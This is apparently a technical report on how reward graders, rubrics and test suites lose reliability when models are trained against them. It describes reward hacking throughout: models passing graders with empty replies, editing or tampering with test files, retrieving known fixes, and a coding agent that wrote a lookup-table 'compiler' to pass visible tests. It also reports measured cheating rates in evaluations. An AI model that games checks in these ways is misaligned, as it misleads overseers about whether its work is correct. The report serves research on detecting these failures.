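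Direct attacks on the two small graders gave little sign of so large a difference. The original accepted 23.6% of empty symbols and the fine-tuned copy accepted 29.5%. Huang and colleagues suggest that their generator was too weak to exploit the original. But the same generator exploited the copy, so its weakness can't be the whole explanation. The prompts also differed in that only the fine-tuned grader's included the question, which Zhao and colleagues' results suggest could matter.

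### Size and reasoning

A larger grader is usually better at difficult comparisons. In an experiment by Plesner and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi summarise, a generator reached a best score of 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter grader and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one. Larger graders are not always better at rejecting empty replies, however. Among the Qwen2.5 graders that Zhao and colleagues tested, those with 7 and 14 billion parameters had good accuracy and fairly few false positives, while the 32- and 72-billion versions accepted more empty replies. The smallest, with 0.5 billion, accepted the fewest, but its verdicts on ordinary answers agreed with human ones only slightly better than chance.

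Huang and colleagues found that larger graders generally resisted attacks better. In their tests, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 0.4% of empty symbols, compared with the 66.8% average for empty replies in the earlier table. The prompt may explain much of the gap. In their accuracy tests, general-purpose graders were not given the question, and the prompt told them to reject nonsensical answers. If the attack tests used the same prompt, both features would have helped the grader reject empty symbols. Specialised training can also undo the benefit of size. A version of Qwen2.5-72B trained for mathematics accepted 12.0% of attacks on average, ten times the rate of the general version.

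Asking a grader to reason before it decides has had mixed results. Zhao and colleagues prompted graders to think step by step, sampled five verdicts and took the majority. For Qwen2.5-72B, the average acceptance rate for empty replies fell from 66.8% to 50.9%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average rose from 12.6% to 40.4%, and the rate on school arithmetic rose from 12.8% to 87.6%.

Huang and colleagues argue that graders that write out their reasoning are easier to attack, because an output can steer the first sentences of the reasoning, which then steer the verdict. They compared such graders with xVerify, a family of models trained to give a verdict directly. The 3-billion-parameter xVerify accepted at most 1.1% of the attacks of each of the six main kinds. When they trained a generator against it, the reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle's score throughout training.

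But answering without reasoning first isn't enough to make a grader resist attacks. Zhao and colleagues told Qwen2.5-72B to answer only yes or no, and it still accepted most empty replies. xVerify and Multi-sub RM resisted attacks far better than most graders, and they both answer directly and were trained on many labelled verdicts. General-Verifier was also trained to grade, but it reasons first, and one empty reply fooled it 87% of the time on competition problems. The combination of direct answers and training on verdicts may explain the resistance, although the graders also differ in their training data. The evidence that xVerify remains reliable as a training signal comes from a single run.

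### Fooling the evaluator as well

When a generator has been trained against a reasoning grader, a high score from a separate grader may not show that its outputs are good. Gupta and Joshi summarise *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), in which Liu and colleagues trained generators on tasks without a mechanical check. Generators exploited graders that did not reason, whatever the graders' size. Generators trained against reasoning graders also scored well with the stronger "gold" grader used for evaluation, because they had learned to write in ways that fooled both graders. One of them won 89.6% of comparisons in the creative-writing part of a public benchmark.

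Most studies in this field detect exploitation by looking for a gap between the training grader's scores and those of a stronger grader. Liu and colleagues' result means that finding no gap is weak evidence that no exploitation occurred, because a generator that exploits a mistake both graders make will raise both scores. Different graders often share mistakes, and *Rubric Dropout* warns that its own stronger grader "is not ground truth".

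GPT-4o, the oracle in Huang and colleagues' experiments, has this weakness in principle. Its verdicts closely matched those of two people on 1,000 ordinary answers, but such answers don't show how it would judge outputs shaped by training. It did detect the symbols and gibberish in their runs, but it might have missed an exploit that looked more like mathematics.

### Rubrics that reward the wrong thing

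Verdict error can grow during training even when a rubric stays fixed. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared a weak training grader's verdicts with those of stronger models. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, on medical rubrics the weak grader credited 10.3% of unmet criteria and missed 6.8% of met ones, so a "met" verdict on a single criterion had a likelihood ratio of about 9. On science rubrics it credited 19.8% of unmet criteria and missed 4.4% of met ones, a ratio of about 5.

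As medical training continued, the trained model earned credit for criteria that it had previously missed. The stronger models judged 39% of these new credits to be wrong early in training and 65% later. This rise could have occurred because the model learned to exploit the grader, or because it had fewer real improvements left to make. Once a model has met the easy criteria, a larger share of its remaining gains may come from the grader's mistakes. The 65% applies only to new credits, so it is not the grader's error rate across all criteria.

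A strong grader in the same role showed no such trend. To test whether the answers had improved, Mahmoud and colleagues had a panel of three frontier models compare the trained model with the original. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it rated the answers on five general qualities without the rubric. If both percentages cover the same prompts, the two kinds of judgement conflicted on at least 64% of them.

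The same panel gave the verdicts with and without the rubric, so a grader that applied the rubric more accurately would probably not have removed the conflict. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the rubric left out important ways an answer can fail. This is the clearest experimental case of criterion error, but this reading assumes that the verdicts without the rubric are closer to intent. A medical rubric could capture clinical content that a general impression misses. Doctors' ratings of the two models would be better evidence than a second verdict from the same panel.

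The choice of measurement also matters. *Rubric Dropout* tracks an "overclaim fraction", the share of criteria that the training grader marks as met and a stronger grader rejects. Both graders use the same rubric, so the fraction can reveal wrong verdicts but stays at zero if the only fault is a missing criterion.

Some flaws in a rubric harm training more than others. In one study cited in Gupta and Joshi's survey, reversing the criteria cut a model's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving some out did much less harm. Omitting a criterion matters most when ignoring it makes the others easier to meet. For example, if no criterion penalises length, a model may meet more criteria by writing longer answers. Writing rubrics from a good reference answer seems to help. In another study in the survey, models trained with such rubrics scored 35.9 on a medical benchmark, compared with 32.0 for rubrics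 written without one. *RubricArmor* (2026) aims to repair faulty rubrics before training starts, since methods that act during training leave the faults in place.

### Planted biases

Real graders have several biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a generator is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by planting known biases in a rubric grader. They could then see when the biased reward began to differ from the unbiased one.

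Gupta and Joshi report that generators exploited six of the eight biases, the first after 68 steps and the last after 478, and never exploited the other two. Generators took longer to exploit biases that had less to do with the task. This fits the results with trigger words in arithmetic, since generators already produce many features related to the task but may have to find unrelated ones by chance.

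The two biases that were not exploited during training might still be exploited in a longer run or by a different generator. Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for the onset of hacking. It flagged all six exploited runs without access to the grader.

### Scoring each step

Process reward models score the reasoning as well as the final answer. This could in theory reduce criterion error, but the models often reward text that only looks like sound reasoning. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment from *Reward under Attack* (2026), in which Tiwari and colleagues trained a generator with GRPO against such a model. When they rephrased the trained generator's responses, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared.

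If rephrasing left the logic intact, at least 43% of the gain came from wording. The other 57% may not reflect better reasoning, since a rephrased solution can keep surface features such as its length or number of steps. One of the study's process reward models had resisted attacks that used its internal calculations to search for high-scoring text, but training still exploited it.

Replacing a check of the answer with step scores can do severe damage. In another experiment in the survey, a model's accuracy on school arithmetic fell from 71% to 31% after training on a process reward model's score for the whole response. The same researchers avoided this by using the process reward model only when every attempt at a question had failed the answer check, so step scores couldn't outweigh a correct answer.

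### Reading web code and operating the page

Web pages are a good test of whether seeing what an output does improves a grader. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team first built a grader that used source code and screenshots. Its checklist averaged 26 items per task. Of these, 38% concerned function, and the rest covered content, appearance, layout, ease of use and technical quality.

This grader ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.91. But it agreed with the human verdict on only 34% to 41% of 15,698 individual comparisons. Many mistakes cancel out in a ranking of models because it averages over hundreds of pages, but they remain in the comparisons between individual outputs that training depends on.

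A static grader also cannot check whether a form rejects bad input or a menu opens. The Qwen Team therefore added a stage in which a program operates the page. A planner reads the page's structure and writes a complete list of actions, such as clicks, scrolling and text to enter. A browser carries out the actions and records what happens. The grader then judges the page using frames from the recording, the source code and the checklist.

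The Qwen Team trained generators with this interactive grader and with two static ones. Under the static graders, the generators wrote longer and longer styling and script code, which raised their scores. With the interactive grader, code length stayed stable and scores on test tasks were higher. A grader that only reads code can mistake extra code for extra functionality, but the interactive grader gives little credit for code that has no new effect on the page.

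Operating the page mainly reduces verdict error. If the checklist doesn't cover whether a keyboard user can reach the menu, a recording won't add that criterion. The planner also chooses every action before the browser performs the first one, so it can't follow up on an unexpected result. This leaves gaps like those in a fixed test suite, and a generator could learn to make only the actions the planner is likely to choose work.

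Human ratings provide some evidence that the interactive grader selects better pages. The Qwen Team had an intermediate model write four versions of each page, then fine-tuned the model on versions the grader selected. Its score on an internal benchmark judged by people rose from 78 to 84. However, the comparison was with the model before this fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much of the gain a static grader would have achieved.

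## How fast reliability falls

Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned grader remained reliable as a reward for about 450 training steps on one collection of mathematics questions, but for only about 200 on science questions. Researchers have also measured the loss of reliability against the trained model's distance from its starting point, the strength of the generator, the length of the task and the release date of the model. There is no general way to convert between these measures.

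### Distance from the starting model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first systematic measurement in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using learned reward models as the checkers. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They had the gold model compare 100,000 pairs of responses and used 90,000 of the comparisons to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a generator against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

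They measured distance by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised generator and the original. One method of optimisation was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the generator writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The other was reinforcement learning. The gold score $R$, set to zero for the original generator, followed a different formula for each:

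$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects how fast the true score rises at first and $\beta$ how fast the proxy's errors eat into the gain. Both constants depend on the reward model and the method. (The second formula has an infinite slope at zero, so it probably fails very close to the start.)

For best-of-$n$, the slope of the true score is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, with a value of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, so the score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, with a value of $\beta$ times that distance. The true score falls back to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-$n$ and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning.

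Take best-of-$n$ with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, values chosen for illustration. The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so each $n$ corresponds to a known distance:

| Samples $n$ | KL divergence | $d$ | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The first ten samples bring 83% of the possible gain. The decline after the peak at 147 samples is slow, and it would take about 24 million samples to fall back to the level of the original generator. The proxy score keeps rising, so someone who saw only that score would have no reason to stop at 147.

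Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data only up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it held when they tested it up to 60,000. But the curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much less regular. One prompt asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 of the generator's answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and the gold model also scored it well. Among 100, the proxy's top answer was about a tornado, with a far higher proxy score but a negative gold score. Among 30,000, the top answer was about a pothole, and the gold model scored it above the sponge.

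Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, and more comparisons generally helped once there were more than about 2,000. A penalty on drift did not change the generator's true score at a given distance. It only made training settle earlier, much as stopping early would. Without the penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to steps. On that assumption, a run whose true score peaks at step 200 would be back at its starting score by about step 540. This conversion works only within one method, because reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same gain.

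Random noise alone can't produce the peak. If the proxy were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected true score would be a fixed fraction of any rise in the proxy:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

where $X$ is the true score and $Z$ the noise. It would go on rising for as long as the proxy did. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those the proxy learned from, which is extremal Goodhart.

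Later work has supported the general shape more than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods that learn directly from preference data without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's preferences as the true score. The formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the best-of-$n$ form, did about equally well, so these data don't show which is right.

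Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, explain the early rise and add a limit that depends on the amount of preference data. They model true scores as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ and prove that the gain over the original generator cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the chance that a given response is a candidate answer to a given prompt. The first part has a simple intuition. The highest of $n$ draws from a normal distribution lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the mean, and picking it costs a KL divergence of about $\log n$, so the gain grows with the square root of $K$.

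The other part means that extra distance stops helping once $K$ passes roughly $\log(pM)$, and that more data raises this ceiling very slowly. Going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by about 10% if $p$ is 1 and about 25% if $p$ is one in a thousand. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Because the law is a ceiling, it predicts when gains should stop but not how steep any fall will be.

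### Why a pass/fail test follows a different curve

A learned preference score has no natural maximum, so training can keep pushing outputs towards stranger extremes, but a test suite's reward cannot exceed 1. Under pure selection, the generator can move no further than the filtered model, which keeps only the passing outputs. The filtered model's KL divergence from the original model is $\log(1/p_0)$, where $p_0$ is the original pass rate. On the hard task used earlier, 1% of outputs were correct and another 5% were wrong but passed, so $p_0$ is 0.06 and the limit is a KL divergence of 2.8, or a $d$ of about 1.7.

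| Pass rate on the hard task | $d$ | Correct outputs | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0 | 1% | 20 |
| 50% | 0.86 | 8% | 2.2 |
| 100% | 1.7 | 17% | 1 |

Under the same assumptions as the earlier selection calculations, the true score has no peak here, and a pass loses most of its value as evidence of correctness in the first half of the optimization.

Reliability can also fall suddenly when an agent learns to exploit the checker. A reward model's errors grow gradually as outputs drift from its training data, but an agent that discovers it can overwrite the test file goes from failing honestly to passing every time with one change of method. A curve fitted to the earlier part of the run would not predict that jump.

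### Training steps

Several studies report the training step at which a generator began to exploit its checker, or at which the effect became obvious. Most of those below appeared earlier in this report. Gupta and Joshi supply three more: Li and colleagues' work on a yes/no grader, Helff and colleagues' work on the logic checker that tests labels rather than rules, and a study of models that generate their own rewards, for instance by treating their majority answer as correct.

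| Checker | Study | Step | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tests, after training on documents that approve of cheating | Jose and Stastny | 10–15 | Nearly every run had learned to cheat |
| Test function open to rewriting | Wu and Tang | about 25 | Lasting return to tampering |
| Matcher accepting answers within 10% | Egashira and colleagues | about 50 | False positive rate near 100% |
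| Rubric grader with planted biases | Wang and colleagues | 68–478 | Exploitation of six biases out of eight |
| Test file open to editing, after distillation | Khalifa and colleagues | about 100 | Two models of six had begun to exploit it |
| Yes/no grader | Li and colleagues | about 170 | Five runs of ten collapsed, mostly to empty outputs |
| Fine-tuned grader | Huang and colleagues | 200–450 | Reward broke away from the oracle |
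| Logic checker | Helff and colleagues | about 250 | Reward and true score drifted apart |
| The model's own answers or confidence | Gupta and Joshi's survey | by about 1,000 | Every such reward had collapsed |
| Weak Python tests | Zhang | none in 800 | Share of false positives did not grow |
| Test file open to editing, no distillation | Khalifa and colleagues | none | Six models of eight never learned to tamper |

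The steps differ in size. Wu and Tang's models made 256 attempts per step and DeepSeek-AI's made 512. Some figures are for the first exploitation and others are for a completed collapse. A run that showed neither gives only a lower bound on the number of steps to failure, because it might have failed later.

Much of the spread could come from how common the exploit was before training. Suppose training doubles the odds of using an exploit every 10 steps. An exploit that starts in 1% of attempts will reach half of attempts after about 66 steps, and one that starts in 0.01% will take about 133. For the first 60 steps, the rarer exploit stays below 1%, where a researcher who inspects a few dozen outputs will probably miss it. Real growth is less regular, but the calculation shows why finding no exploit in the first half of a run is weak evidence that none will appear in the second.

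An onset time also doesn't show how fast reliability then falls. Measuring that requires checking the verdicts as training goes on. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, which used the model's majority answer as the answer key, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, or roughly 12 percentage points per 100 steps, while the reward itself kept rising. A fixed test suite would probably lose accuracy more slowly, since in this set-up the answer key deteriorates along with the model.

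### Strength of the generator

A grader can also lose reliability without any training against it. Zhou and colleagues found that one grader rejected 68% of wrong mathematics answers from a weak generator but 17% of those from a strong one. They defined a generator's strength as its success rate over 64 attempts at each problem. Across their 15 models, acceptance of correct answers rose only slightly with generator strength, so the loss came almost entirely from false positives.

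Gupta and Joshi also report from the same study that a grader rejected 0.6% of correct answers on the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% on the hardest quarter. Developers tend to give stronger generators harder problems, so the effects of problem difficulty and generator strength may occur together. The figures come from different sets of answers, but if they held at once, 51% of correct answers and 83% of wrong ones would pass, and an answer that passed would be less likely to be correct than one that failed.

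A better grader does not always solve the problem. When the generator was strong, filtering its answers with GPT-4o helped only slightly more than filtering them with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

Gao and colleagues optimised generators with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The true score peaked at almost the same distance for both, and the gap between proxy and true scores was also nearly the same. With only two sizes, this is thin evidence. It concerns the error that optimisation adds, so it does not contradict Zhou and colleagues, who measured the error that exists before any optimisation. If both findings hold, a stronger generator would start from a worse position and deteriorate at a similar pace.

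The 15 models also don't come from a single training run. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B differ in maker, size and training data, so the fall from 0.68 to 0.17 doesn't give a rate of decline per training step.

### Length of the task

Passing the tests is less reliable evidence of correctness on longer tasks, even if training has no effect. Suppose every 1,000 lines of code have a 2% chance of containing a fault that the tests miss. A passing program of 5,100 lines, the average for *SpecBench*'s shorter tasks, then has about a 10% chance of hiding a fault. At 45,600 lines, the average for its longest tasks, the chance is about 60%. The 2% is invented, and the real rate is probably higher for the longest programs than for the short ones, because they have hardly any more visible tests.

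Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues found in *SpecBench* that the gap between results on visible and hidden tests widens with code size. This finding is a rate per line of code, and it can't separate the effect of training from the effect of having more code for each test.

Longer runs may also give an agent more chances to look for a shortcut. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an audit for the coding company Cursor, Jain notes that agents attempted reward hacking more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping.

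### Model generations

Between late 2025 and the end of 2026, several organisations published rates of shortcut-taking by released models. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched old test records at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from its cybersecurity tests in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) planted opportunities to cheat, such as a file containing a colleague's answer, in everyday tasks. Gray Swan (2026), a security company, launched a public tracker. The table takes AISI's rates by model from ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026) and Gray Swan's highest rate from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

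| Source | Date | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamin and Edelman (CAISI) | Late 2025 | Successes due to cheating, out of all logged attempts | 0.1% to 4.8%, by benchmark and type |
| AISI | July 2026 | Runs with an attempt to cheat | 7.8% to 14.1%, by model |
| Phan and colleagues | September 2026 | Mainly attempts to use a planted opportunity | 11.2% to 77.9%, by model |
| Gray Swan | December 2026 | Reward hacking in test scenarios | 0.7% to 62.8%, by model |
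| Jain (Cursor) | 2026 | Passing runs that retrieved the known fix | 63%, for one model |

Most of the steep rise within a year in the table comes from differences in what each organisation counted. CAISI's figure of 0.3% for Cybench, a set of security puzzles, is a share of all attempts. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites a later audit of the same benchmark that found cheating in 3.4% of the successful attempts. The two figures would agree if about 9% of CAISI's attempts had succeeded.

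The same model can also score very differently on two tests. GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate was 47% in *CheatBench*, whereas Gray Swan lists it among five models with rates below 10%. The rate also depends on the software around the model. Muse Spark 1.3's average rate in *CheatBench* was 41.6% with its maker's own agent program and 96.6% with a general-purpose one.

AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability, and suggests that the details of a model's training matter more. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*, AISI gave each of five models 475 runs. With so few models, and a margin of error of nearly 3 points either way on a 10% cheating rate, AISI could have missed a modest trend. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, cites an earlier experiment in which more capable models generally cheated more on deliberately impossible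 tasks. Phan and colleagues object that models may treat an obviously impossible task as broken and try to repair it.

In one comparison, the older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted opportunities to cheat than three newer models did, and used a smaller share of those they found, which suggests that cheating rises between generations. But a developer can evidently reduce it from one version to the next, since Claude Opus 5 cheated at an average rate of 48.8% across nine of the categories and its successor, Opus 5.5, at about 11%. Differences between laboratories are larger still. On Gray Swan's tracker, the seven best-ranked models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, while Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in more than half of cases.

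Cursor's audit comes closest to measuring how one checker's reliability changes across successive models. Jain compared scores on the same benchmarks with and without access to the internet and the projects' later history. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 scored 14.8 points higher than Opus 4.6 when both had access, but only 6.0 points higher when neither did. About 60% of the apparent progress therefore depended on access to known fixes. The benefit from access did not grow in this way across GPT models. Without access, Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 9th of 18 entries to last.

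On SWE-bench Pro, 63% of Opus 4.8's passing runs had retrieved the fix. These runs made up about 55 points of its 87.1% score, but sealing the environment lowered the score by only about 14 points, to 73.0%. The model could apparently have passed about three-quarters of those runs without retrieving the fix.

All of these studies measure how often a finished model takes a shortcut when an evaluation offers one, whereas a checker's decline during training is a change in how often wrong outputs pass. A model with a strong disposition to cheat does no damage to a checker it can't reach. If the checker in the running example were open to tampering and every attempt worked, the likelihood ratio of a pass would fall from 9.5 to 5.6 at AISI's lowest rate and to 4.2 at its highest. But AISI counted attempts whether or not they worked, and it reviews transcripts by hand to keep successful cheating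 out of its published results.

### Whether there is a general rate

The evidence doesn't support a single rate at which reliability falls. Two small graders gave opposite results in Huang and colleagues' experiments with the same generator and questions, and the same editable test file corrupted some of Khalifa and colleagues' models but not others. Only the law for learned preference scores keeps the same form across experiments, and its constants must be refitted for each reward model. Gupta and Joshi note that there is no theory of exploitable errors in pass/fail checkers to match the one for random errors.

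A team can still measure how fast reliability falls over a particular stretch of training. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting a checker's error rates on the generator's own outputs at the start and end of training. If those rates showed that the likelihood ratio of a pass had halved over 500 steps, extrapolating to step 1,000 would still be a guess. An exploit that is doubling in frequency every few steps could dominate the outputs well before then, while one that has stopped spreading would cause no further decline.

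## Checks kept out of training

A natural response to this problem is to use one check to supply the reward and a separate, held-out check, whose results are never used in the reward, to decide whether to accept the finished work.

### Independent and shared errors

A held-out check helps to the extent that it rejects the wrong outputs that the training check accepts. Let $s_T$ and $f_T$ be the shares of correct and wrong outputs that pass the training check. Among the outputs that pass it, let $s_{H|T}$ and $f_{H|T}$ be the shares of correct and wrong ones that also pass the held-out check. The likelihood ratio of passing both is

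$$\frac{s_T}{f_T} \times \frac{s_{H|T}}{f_{H|T}}$$

The training check and the held-out check make independent errors if, among correct outputs and also among wrong ones, those that pass the training check are no more likely to pass the held-out check than those that fail it. Their errors are fully shared if both checks are wrong about the same outputs, in which case every wrong output that passes the training check also passes the held-out one.

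Suppose each check passes 95% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones, as in the running example. The table also includes the earlier scenario in which training raises the share of correct outputs from 40% to 50% but teaches the generator to get 60% of its wrong outputs past the training check.

| Out of 1,000 outputs | Correct, pass both | Wrong, pass both | Share of these that are correct | Likelihood ratio |
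|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, independent errors | 361 | 6 | 98% | 90 |
| Before training, shared errors | 380 | 60 | 86% | 9.5 |
| After training, independent errors | 451 | 30 | 94% | 15 |
| After training, shared errors | 475 | 300 | 61% | 1.6 |

If a held-out check's errors are independent of the training checker's, passing it multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 9.5, both before and after training. When the two checkers share the same errors, a pass on the held-out check adds no evidence, and its false positive rate rises to 60% even though nobody trained on its verdicts.

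Measuring each check separately before training wouldn't distinguish these cases, because both checks have a 10% false positive rate in each case. A developer has to collect wrong outputs that pass the training check and see what share the held-out check catches. That share can also vary by kind of error, because a held-out suite cannot catch a program that fails only on inputs missing from both suites.

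### Hidden tests that combine features

*SpecBench* shows how much held-out tests can reveal when they differ in kind from the visible ones. Zhao and colleagues gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a data-format parser (1,500 lines in the reference solution) to an operating system kernel (110,000 lines). Each visible test exercises one feature of the specification, while most hidden tests combine features. For a database, separate visible tests cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, but a single hidden query may need all three. Every task's reference solution passes both suites.

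The agents were Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, the last running several models. An outer search program called each agent repeatedly and used the visible scores to decide which version of the code to develop. Nobody trained the models, so the experiment measures the effect of searching for passing code within one job.

Visible scores were close to 100% in most settings, but hidden scores varied widely. Claude Code's hidden scores were 43 to 48 points below its visible scores, depending on the search method. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none eliminated the gap.

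The paper's summary reports that the gap grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. The detailed results give 27 points, and this slope is for the 90th percentile of the gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed. Code size accounts for about a fifth of the variation. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks below 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks above 25,000 lines.

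On the C compiler task, Codex ran the visible test programs through a compiler already on the machine, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a "compiler" that only looked up each program in the table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search program selected the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

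Deliberate cheating like this was rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the parts did not work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones.

Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too broad. Combining features is harder than implementing them one at a time, so an honest but unfinished program will also have a gap, as the real compiler did. When the researchers added combined tests to the visible suite, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points on one database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely moved on several other tasks. If the agents had only lacked a reason to make the features work together, the extra tests should have helped more consistently. The cause matters less to a developer deciding whether to accept the code, because the code doesn't work either way.

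They also tested the compiler that Carlini's agents had written, which passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Almost all of the difference came from invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that defines the same variable twice. The test suite used during development checked only valid programs, so the compiler could accept invalid ones without failing a test.

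In earlier work on smaller programs, the same group found that the gap widened as search continued. Agents tried to speed up 43 GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The visible score was the kernel's own speed, and the held-out measure was how fast a whole model trained with it. The share of tasks with a visible improvement was higher than the share with a held-out improvement by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100.

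### Hidden tests from the same pool

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found hidden tests much less useful in *EVILGENIE*, a benchmark that gives coding agents opportunities to cheat. They gave Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI 154 hard programming-contest problems, with test files the agents could read and edit. For each problem, they held back a random 30% of the test cases, up to ten.

Across the three agents, 14 submissions passed the visible tests and failed a hidden one. Human reviewers found that seven of these were reward hacking, such as hard-coded answers. Three were "heuristic" solutions, which work on many inputs but don't solve the general problem. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three more heuristic solutions, all from Claude Code, passed the hidden tests as well.

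A model grader did better at detecting reward hacking. On the problems with unambiguous tests, GPT-5, given the problem and the final code, wrongly flagged one solution and missed no known case. But the comparison of graders includes only 12 confirmed cases. The researchers also reviewed few of the solutions that no detector had flagged, so they could have overlooked cheating that every detector missed.

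Most of the contrast with *SpecBench* comes from what the hidden tests covered. The hidden tests in *SpecBench* were designed to cover some of what the visible ones left out. Gabor and colleagues instead drew theirs at random from the same pool as the visible tests, so their hidden and visible tests had the same gaps. A heuristic that gives the right answer on 98% of the inputs in such a pool has an 82% chance of passing ten more tests from it, while a table of memorised answers has almost no chance. A random split therefore usually catches memorisation but often misses code that exploits what the whole pool leaves out.

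The MBPP+ tests that Zhang used as a held-out measure fall between these designs because they add many new inputs but still test one short function at a time.

The two studies also asked different questions. When used to detect cheating, the hidden tests in *EVILGENIE* wrongly flagged four honest attempts. But those four programs were too slow or failed on some inputs, so rejecting them was correct as a judgement of whether the code worked.

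Graders can detect a suspicious method in the code even if no test input exposes it. This advantage may not carry over to programs as large as those in *SpecBench*. Gabor and colleagues cite another study in which graders were much worse at detecting cheating on SWE-bench than on contest problems.

### Graders that make the same mistakes

A developer who holds out a model grader might choose one from a different company, hoping that its errors will be independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested this idea with nine models from seven families. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority label from 100 human annotators counted as correct.

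Kohli recorded which items each grader got wrong and calculated the correlation between every pair of graders. A standard formula from survey statistics converts the average correlation $\bar\phi$ into an effective number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

Here $k$ is the number of graders. The nine votes count in full if $\bar\phi$ is 0 and as a single vote if it is 1. The measured value was 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective votes. Adding more graders with the same average correlation could not raise the effective number of votes above $1/\bar\phi$, or about 2.6.

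The nine graders' majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, almost the same as the best single grader's 71.8%. If the graders had the same error rates but made their errors independently, the vote would have been right on about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

Choosing graders from different companies reduced the correlation between them only slightly. The average correlation was 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and the most closely correlated pair was Claude and Gemini. Asking the graders to reason step by step raised the average to 0.46.

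Some of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, so a grader that disagrees with the human majority is not always wrong. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. On a different task, choosing the better of two responses, it had 1.99.

A panel with few effective votes can still be worth using. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, found that a panel of 21 grader configurations had about 2.6 effective votes but still outperformed every individual grader.

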